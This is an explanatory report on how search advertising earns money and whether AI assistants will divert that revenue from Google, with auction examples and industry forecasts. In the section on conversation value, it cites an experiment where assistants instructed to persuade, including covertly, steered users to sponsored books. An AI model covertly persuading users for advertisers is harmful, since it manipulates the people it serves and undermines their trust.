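# Will AI assistants take search advertising revenue from Google and other search engines?

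## How does search advertising make money, and what would count as a shift?

Search advertising is the sale of ads that appear beside internet search results. It funds almost every general search engine, and Google earns most of the money. Google made more than $146 billion from search ads in 2021, while Microsoft's Bing, its nearest rival, made less than $12 billion in 2022. The US District Court for the District of Columbia reported those figures in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the antitrust ruling that found Google to be an illegal monopolist in search. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reported 2025 revenue of $224.5 billion from Google Search and smaller properties such as Maps and Gmail.

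Since 2023 many people have argued that AI assistants will take search advertising revenue from search engines. An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model and answers questions in conversation. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Those who make this argument expect people to ask an assistant instead of a search engine, and advertisers to follow them, partly because a conversation reveals more about what a person wants than a few keywords do. Testing the argument takes some care because of the way search ads are sold. A search engine can lose many searches without losing revenue, and its revenue can keep growing even while assistants take a large amount of advertising money from it.

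### The auction

Search ads have no price list. An advertiser chooses keywords, writes an ad and names the most it will pay for a click. Each time someone types a query, the search engine holds an auction among the ads whose keywords match, in the split second before the results page appears. Google's *The ad auction* takes the query "pizza delivery" as its example: the system collects the matching ads, throws out any that target another country or fall below a quality standard, and ranks the rest. The winners pay only if the user clicks. (Banner ads on ordinary websites work differently, since there the advertiser pays each time the ad appears on someone's screen.)

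Because only clicks bring in money, the highest bid may not be the most valuable one. A $5 bid earns nothing if nobody clicks on the ad. Search engines at first ranked advertisers by bid alone, as *Ranking and Tradeoffs in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2013) recounts, and Google then moved to ranking by the bid multiplied by the estimated chance of a click, which is the revenue the search engine can expect from showing the ad. Feldman and Muthukrishnan (2008), in *Algorithmic Methods for Sponsored Search Advertising*, give the pricing rule that goes with this ranking. If *b* is an advertiser's bid and *α* is its click-through rate, meaning the probability that a person who looks at the ad will click on it, then the advertiser in position *i* pays

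price per click = (*b* of the next advertiser down × *α* of the next advertiser down) ÷ own *α*

That is the lowest bid that would have held the position. Suppose three shoe shops compete for two places on the page.

| Shop | Bid | Click-through rate | Bid × rate | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.00 | 10% | 0.30 | First | $2.00 |
| B | $4.00 | 5% | 0.20 | Second | $2.40 |
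| C | $2.00 | 6% | 0.12 | None | None |

Shop B bids the most and comes second, because half as many people click on its ad. It also pays more per click than the shop above it. If 1,000 people look at both ads, A gets 100 clicks and pays $200, B gets 50 clicks and pays $120, and the search engine collects $320. (This ignores the fact that fewer people look at ads lower down.)

If shop B moves its whole budget to an AI assistant, shop C takes second place. A now has only C to beat, so A's price drops to 0.12 ÷ 0.10, or $1.20. C has no one below it, and according to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, an advertiser with no eligible rival pays a reserve price, the minimum the search engine will accept. If that is 50 cents, the search engine now collects $120 from A and $30 from C. Its revenue has fallen by $170, which is more than the $120 B was paying, even though clicks have risen from 150 to 160.

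An auction with only three bidders exaggerates how much the price falls when one leaves. With thirty, the next-highest bidder would be close behind and the price would hardly change. Minimum scores also keep prices up where there are few competitors. In the example in Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser with a score of 50 pays just enough to beat a minimum of 40, because its nearest rival, at 30, has not qualified. Still, when an advertiser leaves, some of the lost revenue comes from lower prices paid by the remaining advertisers.

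The real auction has more inputs. Google lists six main factors, including the quality of the page behind the ad and the searcher's location and device. The formula revealed at the antitrust trial is bid × predicted click-through rate − *β*, where *β* stands for "blindness" and adjusts for people's future engagement with ads. A large part of the case for assistants depends on a separate question, which is how much value bidders get from better targeting.

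### From searches to dollars

Over a month or a year, billions of these auctions add up to a total that splits into four parts:

revenue = queries × share of queries with ads × paid clicks per query with ads × cost per click

Queries are all the searches people make, and the share with ads is the fraction that show at least one ad. Paid clicks per query with ads is the average number of ad clicks each of those searches produces, and cost per click is the average price an advertiser pays for a click. If 20% of 1,000 queries carry ads, and each of those 200 produces an average of 0.3 paid clicks at $1 per click, the search engine earns $60.

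| What happens | Queries | Queries with ads | Paid clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | $60 |
| 100 searches without ads disappear | 900 | 200 | 60 | $60 |
| 100 searches disappear at random | 900 | 180 | 54 | $54 |
| 100 searches with ads disappear | 900 | 100 | 30 | $30 |

The same 10% drop in searches costs the search engine anywhere from nothing to half its revenue. Revenue per query can also be misleading. In the second row, it rises from 6 cents to 6.7 cents even though the number of ad clicks hasn't increased.

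The 20% in the example is realistic. The District Court found that about 80% of Google's queries are noncommercial, meaning that Google does not try to earn money from them by showing a search ad. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that 20% to 30% of Bing's queries are commercial and show ads. The Google figure comes from an internal document describing the situation in January 2020, according to the plaintiffs' court filing reproduced in *How Does Google Make Money*. Kantak (2020), a vice president in Google's advertising business, wrote in *How Google Search ads work* that 80% of searches over the previous four years had no ads at the top of the results, and that fewer than 5% had four text ads there. This count leaves out ads at the bottom of the page, so the two 80% figures measure slightly different things. Both date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

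The share of queries with ads depends on advertisers as well as searchers. Google judges whether a query has commercial intent by whether any advertiser will pay to appear beside it. According to Kantak, users saw 40% fewer top text ads per search in April 2020 than a year earlier, at a time when companies were cutting their budgets and people were searching less for things to buy. If advertisers left for assistants, some queries would lose their ads even if users didn't change their habits.

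Queries that carry ads also differ in how much they earn. Search Engine Land's *20 most profitable Google queries revealed during antitrust trial* published another trial exhibit, which listed the searches that brought Google the most US revenue in one week of September 2018. The top five were "iPhone 8", "iPhone 8 plus", "auto insurance", "car insurance" and "cheap flights". The District Court found that the top five queries by volume were instead navigational, meaning that people typed a name such as "Amazon" to reach a website they already had in mind. An assistant that took over insurance shopping would therefore reduce Google's revenue by far more than insurance's share of searches would suggest.

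Outsiders cannot find values for most of the terms in this equation. Alphabet (2026), in its report for the second quarter, defines paid clicks as engagement by users, including clicks on ads on Google's search pages and on its other properties, such as Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play. It defines cost per click as click-driven revenue divided by the number of paid clicks. The published click measure therefore combines the first three terms of the equation, includes clicks from outside search, and is given only as a percentage change from the year before. A 13% rise in paid clicks and a 3% rise in cost per click imply growth of about 16%, roughly consistent with the nearly 17% that Alphabet reported for the revenue line. But a reader of the accounts cannot tell whether clicks rose because people searched more, more searches carried ads, or more people clicked. Alphabet attributes the changes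 to "interrelated factors" such as advertiser spending, product and policy changes, and the mix of devices and countries, but does not quantify any of them.

### The purchase funnel

Whether a search carries ads, and how expensive they are, depends largely on how close the searcher is to buying. Marketers picture the route to a purchase as a funnel. A person becomes aware of a need or a product at the top, compares options in the middle, and buys at the bottom. Someone renovating a kitchen might start by searching for "how to make a dark kitchen brighter", then "best under-cabinet lights", and finally the name of a particular lamp and the word "price". The first search may show no ads, while several shops will want to appear beside the last.

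Advertisers mostly use search ads at the bottom of the funnel. Searchers reveal an interest while they have it, unlike people scrolling past a banner ad. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote in a 2008 email quoted by the District Court that "search ads help satisfy demand, while brand advertising helps to create demand". One trial expert reviewed documents and testimony from advertisers and found that 64% of them placed display advertising higher in the funnel than search, and none placed it lower.

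The value of advertising also varies within search. Jansen and Schuster (2011), in *Bidding on the buying funnel for sponsored search and keyword advertising*, analysed nearly 7 million records from a large US retailer's search campaign, which ran for 33 months and cost $56 million. They sorted the retailer's search phrases into awareness, research, decision and purchase, and found that the awareness phrases cost less and brought in more sales revenue than the purchase phrases. This counts against the assumption that top-of-funnel searches are commercially worthless. But the study covered one retailer and only phrases it had already thought worth bidding on, so the result has no bearing on the many exploratory searches that attract no bids. The sales revenue also went to the retailer, while the search engine received only the lower price paid for clicks on the awareness phrases.

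A fall in exploratory searches does not show whether Google has also lost the more valuable searches that come later in the funnel. A person who explores kitchen lighting with an assistant may then type the name of the chosen lamp into Google, so Google loses a low-earning search but keeps the valuable one. Or the person may go straight from the assistant to a shop, and Google loses both.

### Where the money can go

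Suppose an assistant begins to sell ads and earns $10 in its first month. The search engine in the example was earning $60, and whether it still earns that much depends on where the $10 came from.

Suppose a search engine earns $60 from a shoe shop's ads, and the shop then spends $10 on ads in a rival's AI assistant. If the shop took the $10 out of its search budget, the search engine has lost that money to the assistant. This is called diversion, and it is what most people have in mind when they say assistants will take Google's revenue. If the $10 came from a fund for experiments or from the shop's television budget, it is new spending as far as search is concerned, and the search engine still earns $60. An assistant's advertising sales can therefore overstate what search engines have lost. They can also understate it, because when users leave for an assistant that shows no ads, the search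 engine loses their clicks at once, while advertisers may keep the money or spend it on Facebook.

Growth in the use of a rival service does not establish diversion either. Shoppers can search on Amazon without using Google, but the District Court found no evidence that every Amazon user is a loss to Google. Google concluded in a 2018 analysis that Android users who were active on Amazon's app each brought it an extra $2.31 in search revenue. The analysis was Google's own, and people who shop a lot may simply use both services, but it is a reason to ask for more than usage figures. The court also found no evidence that advertisers had ever shifted significant spending away from search ads, and a JPMorgan Chase witness testified that the bank could not move its paid search budget to ads across ordinary web pages. These findings rest on a trial held in autumn 2023 and concern the older alternatives,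 chiefly display and social media, so separate evidence is needed on how advertisers treat assistants.

Cannibalization is the loss of Google's ad revenue to the AI answers it now writes itself. An answer at the top of the page may give the user less reason to click on an ad. Suppose that 50 of the 200 queries with ads now get such an answer and that paid clicks on them fall from 0.3 to 0.1 per query. At $1 per click, revenue drops from $60 to $50 without any of it going to a competitor. Revenue could also rise if the new format draws more clicks or better-paid ones. Alphabet would report either result in the same revenue line as the rest of search, so a loss to ChatGPT and a loss to Google's own summaries would look the same in its accounts.

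Revenue also depends on prices, which Google can change regardless of what assistants do. The District Court described several "pricing knobs". One of them, "squashing", raises the runner-up's predicted click-through rate so that the winner has to pay more. In the shoe auction, raising shop B's rate from 5% to 6% would increase shop A's price from $2.00 to $2.40, even though the shops and their bids stayed the same. Another knob randomly swaps the scores of the top two bidders. Google's tests before introducing it indicated that the cost of top-slot clicks would rise by nearly 6% on computers and tablets and nearly 5% on phones. The plaintiffs' economist, Michael Whinston, estimated that the cost per click of Google's text ads doubled between 2013 and 2021.

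Higher prices can hide lost clicks in the accounts. If assistants took away 10% of paid clicks and the average price rose by 12%, revenue would still grow by about 1%. But Google acknowledged in a 2018 strategy document that advertisers might leave if prices rose above a certain level, though it believed prices were still well below that level.

### A loss that never appears in the accounts

Assistants could reduce a search engine's revenue without the loss appearing in its accounts. Suppose it earns $60 this year and $66 next year, but would have earned $70 next year if assistants had never existed. Its accounts would show a $6 gain even though assistants had cost it $4, because accounts don't record what a company would have earned otherwise. Alphabet's reported search revenue grew by 13% in 2025, so it did not fall that year, but that figure doesn't show whether growth would have been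 10% or 18% without ChatGPT.

Measuring a shortfall of this kind takes a comparison group. In 2020, Home Depot switched off its paid search ads in some US markets to measure the effect on its revenue. The District Court blacked out the figures but reported that advertisers who ran such tests lost revenue. For six weeks in 2017, Google charged 15% of advertisers much higher prices for ads with extra text and links, and found that about half of the initial revenue gain lasted. Nobody can run a similar test by switching off ChatGPT in randomly chosen US cities, so the alternatives are to compare revenue with its earlier trend, or heavy users of assistants with light ones. Both comparisons can mislead, because revenue trends change for many reasons and people who take up assistants early may always have searched differently.

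The same problem applies to a fall. If search revenue dropped next year, the accounts would show the drop at once, but not whether assistants caused it. The number of top text ads on Google fell by 40% in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

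## Who predicted that assistants would take search advertising, and on what grounds?

People began predicting that assistants would take Google's advertising within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Newsletter writers, Microsoft, research firms, banks and OpenAI itself have all made some version of the prediction since. Few of them set out the whole argument, which needs five premises:

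1. People take questions to assistants that they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. Measurements of how much people search after they start using assistants test this.
2. Some of those questions have commercial value. Google's search revenue since 2023 is the main evidence.
3. Assistants can sell ads against the questions they receive. The test is how much advertising ChatGPT and its rivals have sold, and whether a conversation is worth more to an advertiser than a query.
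4. Advertisers pay for those ads out of their search budgets instead of spending more in total. Only evidence about whose budgets paid for assistants' ads can settle this.
5. An incumbent search engine cannot offer the same product without hurting its own revenue. What Google earns from its AI answers tests this, as do the results of Bing and Baidu.

Google could also lose revenue because of assistants that never sell an ad, but then the money would not go to them.

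### The innovator's dilemma

The fifth premise has the longest history. Ben Thompson set it out in January 2023 in *AI and the Big Five*, an article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, drawing on Clayton Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Christensen separated sustaining technologies, which improve a product in ways its main customers already value, from disruptive ones, which start out worse by those standards but are often cheaper, simpler or more convenient. Managers at established companies dismiss the disruptive product because their own is better, but the disruptive product then improves. Thompson's example was Kodak, which invented the digital camera but made its money from film.

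Thompson thought assistants were a problem for Google because it earns money only when users choose something to click on, whereas an assistant is supposed to give the right answer straight away, leaving nothing to choose. He did not think Google lacked the technology, since it had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He had raised the same problem seven years earlier about Google's voice assistant, comparing it to the "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which skips the results page and so earns Google nothing.

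AI answers are a much smaller risk to a small search engine. Suppose they cut revenue per query by a sixth, from 6 cents to 5. A search engine then needs 20% more queries to earn what it did before. One with 5% of all searches would have to reach 6%, but one with 90% would need 108%, which is impossible unless people search more in total. Thompson thought Bing should take the risk for a similar reason, since its revenue was a small part of Microsoft's.

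Thompson conceded that the searches that earn Google the most, such as travel and insurance, may not suit a chat interface. He also gave no date for Google's decline, because he had predicted its peak once before and been "hilariously wrong". Om Malik was less cautious. In *Google's real googly* (om.co, 2024), he argued that Google was as poorly equipped to respond to ChatGPT as IBM and Microsoft had been to respond to their own challengers.

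If the dilemma were this severe, Google should have held back. In mid-2025, EMARKETER, a firm that forecasts advertising spending, expected Google to "hesitate to fully implement AI search at a large scale" until it knew more about the economics, according to MediaPost's *AI Search Ad Spend To Reach $26B By 2029* (2025). That prediction now looks wrong. Google had already put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary results, in October 2024, and it extended them to 11 more countries in December 2025. By February 2026, more than 75 million people a day were using AI Mode, the part of Google Search that replies entirely through an AI conversation, according to PPC Land's *EMARKETER says US AI ad spend hits $68bn by 2030* (2026). Google was therefore willing to copy the product, but this doesn't show whether doing so reduced its revenue.

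### Microsoft and the $2 billion point

Microsoft launched a new Bing with a built-in chat assistant on 7 February 2023, and its finance executives made the commercial case to investors the same day. In Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023), Phil Ockenden, the finance chief for Windows, devices and search, described each percentage point of search advertising share gained as "a $2 billion revenue opportunity". That is 1% of the $200 billion search advertising market, which Microsoft estimated as about 40% of the just over $500 billion digital advertising market in 2022.

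Ockenden expected both more searches and higher ad prices. Better answers would attract users, and more users would attract advertisers. Bing would also have more information about what each person was trying to do, so people might see fewer ads but each would be worth more. Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, made the same prediction about fewer and better ads in Fortune's *The new Bing is out* (2023). When an analyst asked about the cost of AI answers, chief financial officer Amy Hood replied that each new user would still add to profit, because Microsoft was starting from a small share.

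Fortune put Bing's share of US desktop searches below 10%, against 84% for Google. Microsoft's search and news advertising had brought in just over $12 billion in the previous 12 months, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft reveals new search engine and browser with AI copilot*, so gaining six points of market share would have doubled that revenue.

But Microsoft never said how many points it expected to gain, or by when. The $2 billion figure tells investors what a point would be worth if Microsoft won one, so it cannot be right or wrong as a forecast. The implied promise of a gain in share did not come true quickly. A year later, TheWrap's *Will Search Engine Traffic Really Drop 25% by 2026, As Gartner Predicts?* noted that Bing had hardly gained any share in 2023. (Its revenue since then is a longer story.)

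Some analysts were watching Amazon instead. EMARKETER's *Microsoft's advertising moves in 5 charts* (2023) put Amazon's share of US search advertising at about four times Microsoft's and forecast that the gap would widen, partly because people buy things on Amazon. The forecast predated the new Bing, but it has held up better than the excitement about the launch. According to PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026), Google's share of search ad spending was on course to fall to 48.5% in 2026, its first time below half in more than 20 years, and Amazon was taking the largest part of the share Google lost. Google's falling share is therefore weak evidence that assistants are taking its revenue.

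### Gartner's 25%

The research firm Gartner (2024) predicted in a press release on 19 February 2024 that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026, and that search marketing would lose market share to chatbots and other "virtual agents". Its analyst Alan Antin reasoned that generative AI tools were becoming "substitute answer engines" for queries people would previously have typed into a search engine. The press release did not give a starting year, a list of the search engines covered or a method. Search Engine Land noted at the time that a prediction is "just a guess", though it considered Gartner's predictions usually well informed.

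The forecast's date has now arrived, and the prediction looks wrong. Gartner has also retreated from the reasoning behind it. In a survey of 377 US consumers that Gartner (2026) reported in January, only about a third thought chatbots were as effective as search engines for learning something new. Gartner concluded that AI tools were "far from replacing traditional channels" and were adding to people's research habits. But it asked consumers for their opinions, and someone who prefers Google may still take a quarter of their questions elsewhere.

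Alphabet doesn't report the number of searches, so its accounts can't show whether Gartner was right about search volume. Paid clicks rose 13% in the second quarter of 2026, which would be surprising if a quarter of commercial searches had disappeared, but Gartner could still have been right if the lost searches were ones without ads. The claim about search marketing is easier to judge, because forecasters put AI search at only a few percent of search advertising in 2026, even counting Google's own AI products.

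### What analysts expect advertisers to spend

In June 2025, Wells Fargo analysts led by Ken Gawrelski forecast that ChatGPT would have 30% of a $340 billion search advertising market by 2030, with the gains coming "largely at Google's expense", according to *Wells Fargo forecasts ChatGPT to generate $100B in advertising revenue by 2030* (2025). They also expected Google's share of search to fall from 90% to 60%, according to TipRanks' *ChatGPT set to disrupt Google's search ad dominance, warns Wells Fargo*. They estimated that ChatGPT already handled nearly 8% of searches worldwide, though it had not yet affected the ad market. It also had more than 500 million weekly users, 95% of them on the free plan, so they expected OpenAI to start selling ads within a year, which it did in February 2026.

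The bank assumed that the market would grow by 8% a year, which implies a total of about $231 billion in 2025. If the shares apply to ad revenue, Google's revenue would fall only slightly, from $208 billion in 2025 to $204 billion in 2030. But in 2030 it would earn $102 billion less than if it had kept its 90% share.

OpenAI's own projections are just as high. It told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Five days after that report, Barclays forecast $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT targets Google's $224bn search ad business with $102bn bet* (2026). The Barclays forecast may not be independent, because The Information attributes the same two figures to OpenAI. Mark Mahaney of the investment bank Evercore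 ISI was more cautious. He expected several billion dollars in 2026 and $25 billion or more by 2030, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI could generate $25 billion in annual ad revenue by 2030*.

OpenAI has almost certainly missed its 2026 figure of $2.5 billion, and Mahaney's "several billion" looks out of reach too. To earn $2.5 billion between their launch on 9 February and the end of December, ChatGPT's ads would have needed an average run rate (revenue over a short period, scaled up to a year) of about $2.8 billion. The run rate was about $100 million in late March. *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief announced a run rate of $3 billion in December, but that this was based on a single day of spending, Cyber Monday.

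Forecasts for the whole category are harder to compare because forecasters disagree about what belongs in it. EMARKETER's *AI search ads surge forward while advertisers wait for the proof* puts US spending on AI search ads at $2.08 billion in 2026, rising to $25.93 billion in 2029. The firm's newer *US AI Advertising Forecast 2026* (Elliott, 2026) puts 2026 spending at $32.03 billion. This figure is about fifteen times larger mainly because it includes ordinary search ads that happen to appear next to an AI Overview. Ads placed beside AI content make up more than 80% of the total.

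| Forecaster | What it covers | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMARKETER, earlier series | US ads in AI search | $2.08 billion | $25.93 billion in 2029 |
| Elliott, EMARKETER | US ads in and beside AI answers | $32.03 billion | $68.25 billion in 2030 |
| Elliott, EMARKETER | US ads in standalone chatbots | Under $1 billion | Just over $5 billion in 2030 |
| OpenAI | Its own ads | $2.5 billion | $100 billion in 2030 |
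| WPP Media, December 2026 | AI search ads worldwide | $9.8 billion | Over $120 billion in 2030 |

In June, the *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026) from WPP Media, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, put AI search advertising at $5.1 billion for the year. By December the estimate had nearly doubled to $9.8 billion, of which $5.1 billion was in China and $3 billion in the US, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *WPP Media预测2027年生成式AI搜索广告收入达229亿美元，传统搜索广告2028年见顶* (2026). The US had accounted for 60% of the June total, or about $3.1 billion, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*. The increase therefore came from outside the US and does not indicate that ChatGPT or Google's AI ads were doing better in the US. Even the current-year figures are partly guesswork, because advertisers cannot buy space beside AI Overviews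 separately. Kate Scott-Dawkins, who leads the forecast, called it "an exercise in modelling an abstraction of reality".

WPP Media also expects traditional search advertising to peak at $298.6 billion in 2028 and fall to $249.9 billion by 2031, which would be its first sustained decline. Google's ad revenue would not necessarily fall, because WPP Media counts ads in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode as AI search. If advertisers moved spending from ordinary Google results pages to AI Mode, traditional search revenue would fall, but Google would still receive the money.

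The forecasters think that budgets will move. Scott-Dawkins told Digiday that some of the money would come from traditional search and some from e-commerce advertising. The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026) reports that traditional search budgets are already supplying much of AI search's growth. MediaPost's *Thar's Gold In Them Thar LLMs, Just Not For Advertising* (2026) points out an oddity in WPP Media's June numbers. AI search was forecast to add nearly $100 billion by 2030, yet growth in total advertising was forecast to slow from 8.9% to 6.5%. This would make sense if the money were mostly moving between channels, although growth would slow in a maturing market anyway.

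### The doubters

Nate Elliott, who wrote EMARKETER's June forecast, is among the most outspoken critics of the bullish numbers. Elliott estimates that OpenAI expects about $50 billion in US ad revenue in 2030, and thinks the whole US market for chatbot ads will be a tenth of that. Elliott argues that search ads worked because people were already looking for something to buy, whereas much of what they do with ChatGPT is debugging code or drafting emails. ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are therefore a bad measure of what Google stands to lose, although a low share of commercial queries wouldn't by itself prevent chatbot ads from succeeding, since most Google searches don't carry ads either.

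Elliott also doubts that chatbots can show enough ads, since earning even $5 billion from ads would require one in nearly every commercial answer. The price of ChatGPT's ads fell from $60 per thousand views at launch to $25 within nine weeks, and EMARKETER expects about $15 by 2030. The launch price is an unreliable baseline because OpenAI was then selling only to advertisers who would commit at least $200,000. Still, OpenAI's target becomes much harder to reach if each ad earns a quarter of what the first ones did.

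Other doubters think Google can absorb the new product. Keith Johnston of the research firm Forrester dismissed the story of AI killing search as "Clean. Moral. Wrong." in *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* (2026), written after Google's search revenue had grown by 19% in a year. He noted that the companies supposedly killing search were racing to rebuild advertising inside their own AI products. Elliott agrees that Google has the advantage and expects most consumer use of AI to take place on Google Search and its AI tools. EMARKETER (2026) models a case in which chatbot ads seriously damage other AI advertising, but its example is Google's own Gemini, where ads would arrive in 2027 and draw money from Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. Much of that money would therefore move from one Google product to another.

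EMARKETER also argues that AI users search more often than other people. This is the weakest part of the opposing case as it stands, because those people may always have searched more. Showing that AI causes the extra searches would take data on the same people before and after they adopted it. EMARKETER forecasts that traditional search advertising in the US will keep growing through 2030, while WPP Media expects the worldwide total to peak in 2028.

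## Is a conversation worth more to an advertiser than a search query?

An AI assistant that knows more about what a user wants can't necessarily charge more for an ad, and in some auctions it would have to charge less. Microsoft's executives predicted in 2023 that people using an assistant would see fewer ads but that each ad would be worth more. That sounds plausible because someone who would type only "running shoes" into Google might tell an assistant about flat feet, a first marathon in October and a budget of $120.

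### What an advertiser can afford to pay

An advertiser will bid at most its profit per sale multiplied by its conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a sale. If 2% of the people who click on a shoe ad buy a pair, and the shop makes $50 on each pair, a click is worth 2% × $50 = $1. If an assistant sends people who buy 4% of the time, a click from it is worth $2.

The shop's total spending may not change, though. Suppose 100 people click on its ad in a search engine and two of them buy, so the shop can pay up to $100 for those clicks. Now suppose an assistant identifies 50 of the people who would never buy and shows them something else. The conversion rate doubles to 4% and the shop will pay up to $2 per click, but it gets only 50 clicks, so its limit is still $100. For total spending to rise, another advertiser has to want the other 50 people, or the ad has to produce sales that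 would not otherwise have happened. Hummel and McAfee (2016) write in *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?* that the industry worried about better targeting partly because advertisers stop paying to reach people who don't want their products.

An assistant might produce extra sales by persuading people to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this on 2,012 frequent ebook readers. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

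| How people shopped | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, plus "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% |

Moving the sponsored books from a search page to a conversation made no statistically significant difference. Nearly all the gain came from the assistant's sales talk, which advertisers can't currently buy. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the major assistants keep clearly labelled ads visually separate from their answers. Today's ads are therefore closest to the neutral placement, which did about as well as search.

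The experiment also leaves it unclear whether persuasion increases total sales. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the assistant had persuaded kept theirs no more often than the others. The assistant changed which book they chose but apparently didn't make them want it more. A publisher would still pay well to have its own book chosen, and labeling the promotions barely weakened the effect. Companies that run assistants could therefore make their ads far more valuable if they were willing to promote products openly in the answers.

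### When better targeting lowers the price

Even if a click is worth more to an advertiser, its price may not rise, because the winner of a search-style auction pays only enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose two shops, one selling road-running shoes and the other trail-running shoes, compete for a single ad space. Each values a click from its own kind of runner at $4 and a click from the other kind at nothing, and there are equal numbers of road and trail runners.

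If neither shop can tell which kind of runner is looking, a click is worth $2 to each on average, so both bid $2 and the winner pays $2. If the assistant reveals that this person runs on trails, the trail shop bids $4 and the road shop bids nothing. The trail shop then pays only the reserve price, or nothing if there is no reserve.

Levin and Milgrom (2009), in *Online Advertising*, applied this argument to internet ads, warning that very fine targeting creates "thinner markets". They cite suggested prices on Facebook of 3 to 13 cents per click for reaching Harvard economics majors, compared with 54 to 71 cents for Harvard graduates in general. The two groups differ in other ways, so this is only an illustration. Hummel and McAfee trace the underlying result about two bidders to a 1983 paper by Thomas Palfrey and show that it also holds when one bidder is stronger than the other.

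More bidders can reverse the result. Suppose a second road shop and a second trail shop join the auction. When the runner's type is hidden, all four shops bid $2 and the price is still $2. When it is visible, two shops bid $4 for each runner, and the price rises to $4.

A reserve price can also help. With only the original two shops, a reserve of $3 would earn the assistant $3 per click, more than the $2 it earned when the types were hidden. But this works because the assistant's operator knows the click is worth exactly $4. In practice the operator would have to guess, and if it set the reserve too high, it would sell nothing. Hummel and McAfee found that even with the best reserve price, targeting usually doesn't raise revenue when there are only two similar bidders.

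Most shops would value some runners a little more than others, rather than wanting only one kind. Suppose each shop's value for a click is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. Without targeting, every shop bids the average, $2.

| Number of bidders | Price without targeting | Average price with targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.00 | $1.33 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.40 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $3.27 |

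Hummel and McAfee prove that, for a wide range of value distributions, better targeting raises auction revenue when there are at least four similar bidders, because the second-highest of four values is usually above the average. If some bidders are stronger than others, better targeting still raises revenue in their model as long as the strongest wins less than 30.4% of the time. Auctions for several positions on a page need more bidders, unless the top positions get most of the clicks. This difference slightly favours assistants, which may have room for only one ad.

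Four bidders may not be enough when a request is very specific. Plenty of shops want to reach someone looking for running shoes, but perhaps only one sells wide vegan trail shoes in size 15. Hummel and McAfee also model ads that either suit a person or are worthless. In that model, targeting raises revenue from four bidders only if each ad has at least about a 23% chance of suiting the person. With ten bidders, the threshold is about 2.5%. *Targeting in Advertising Markets* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the price of ads rises and then falls as targeting improves.

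The effect of conversations on cost per click should therefore vary by product. Dozens of companies compete for people who want car insurance or flights, so knowing more about each person should raise prices there. Prices are more at risk of falling for niche products and on new assistants that have signed up few advertisers. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt, 2026) notes that most empirical studies have found that richer targeting increases both ad prices and revenue. Revenue can also rise when prices fall, because people click more on relevant ads. If the price per click drops by 20% and clicks increase by 40%, revenue grows by 12%.

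An assistant can also use what it knows about a user to choose an ad without telling the bidders. Levin and Milgrom describe how a cable company could sell Ford a slot across its whole audience, then show a minivan ad to families and a sports car ad to football fans. The auction stays competitive because every carmaker wants the slot, and viewers still see a relevant ad. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) shows that a seller earns most by letting bidders learn their exact value when it is low, but only that it is high when it is high, because competition is weakest among bidders with high values.

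Tunuguntla and colleagues go further by redesigning the auction. Advertisers name a price for each type of user, but the seller doesn't tell them which type a given user is. In simulations based on bids from a large online retailer, this raised revenue by 91% compared with the kind of auction search engines use. One retailer's simulated revenue is a weak basis for predicting what an assistant would earn, but the result suggests that auction design can fix much of the thin-market problem.

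### What a conversation reveals

A long prompt includes details that a keyword leaves out, such as the person's budget and what they want the product for. Follow-up questions show how the need changes. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family planning a trip to New York, where the answer moves from attractions to hotels, transport and costs. Each topic suits a different advertiser. Memory adds facts from earlier conversations, so an assistant may already know that the family has a toddler and doesn't like to fly.

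Technology companies already use some of this information. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that OpenAI matches ads to the context of a conversation and that Google uses both the query and the AI-written answer to choose ads for AI Overviews. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads across its apps. So this information isn't exclusive to Google's challengers. A series of ordinary searches can also reveal a lot, as with the person renovating a kitchen, so comparing a long prompt with a single keyword exaggerates how much more information an assistant has.

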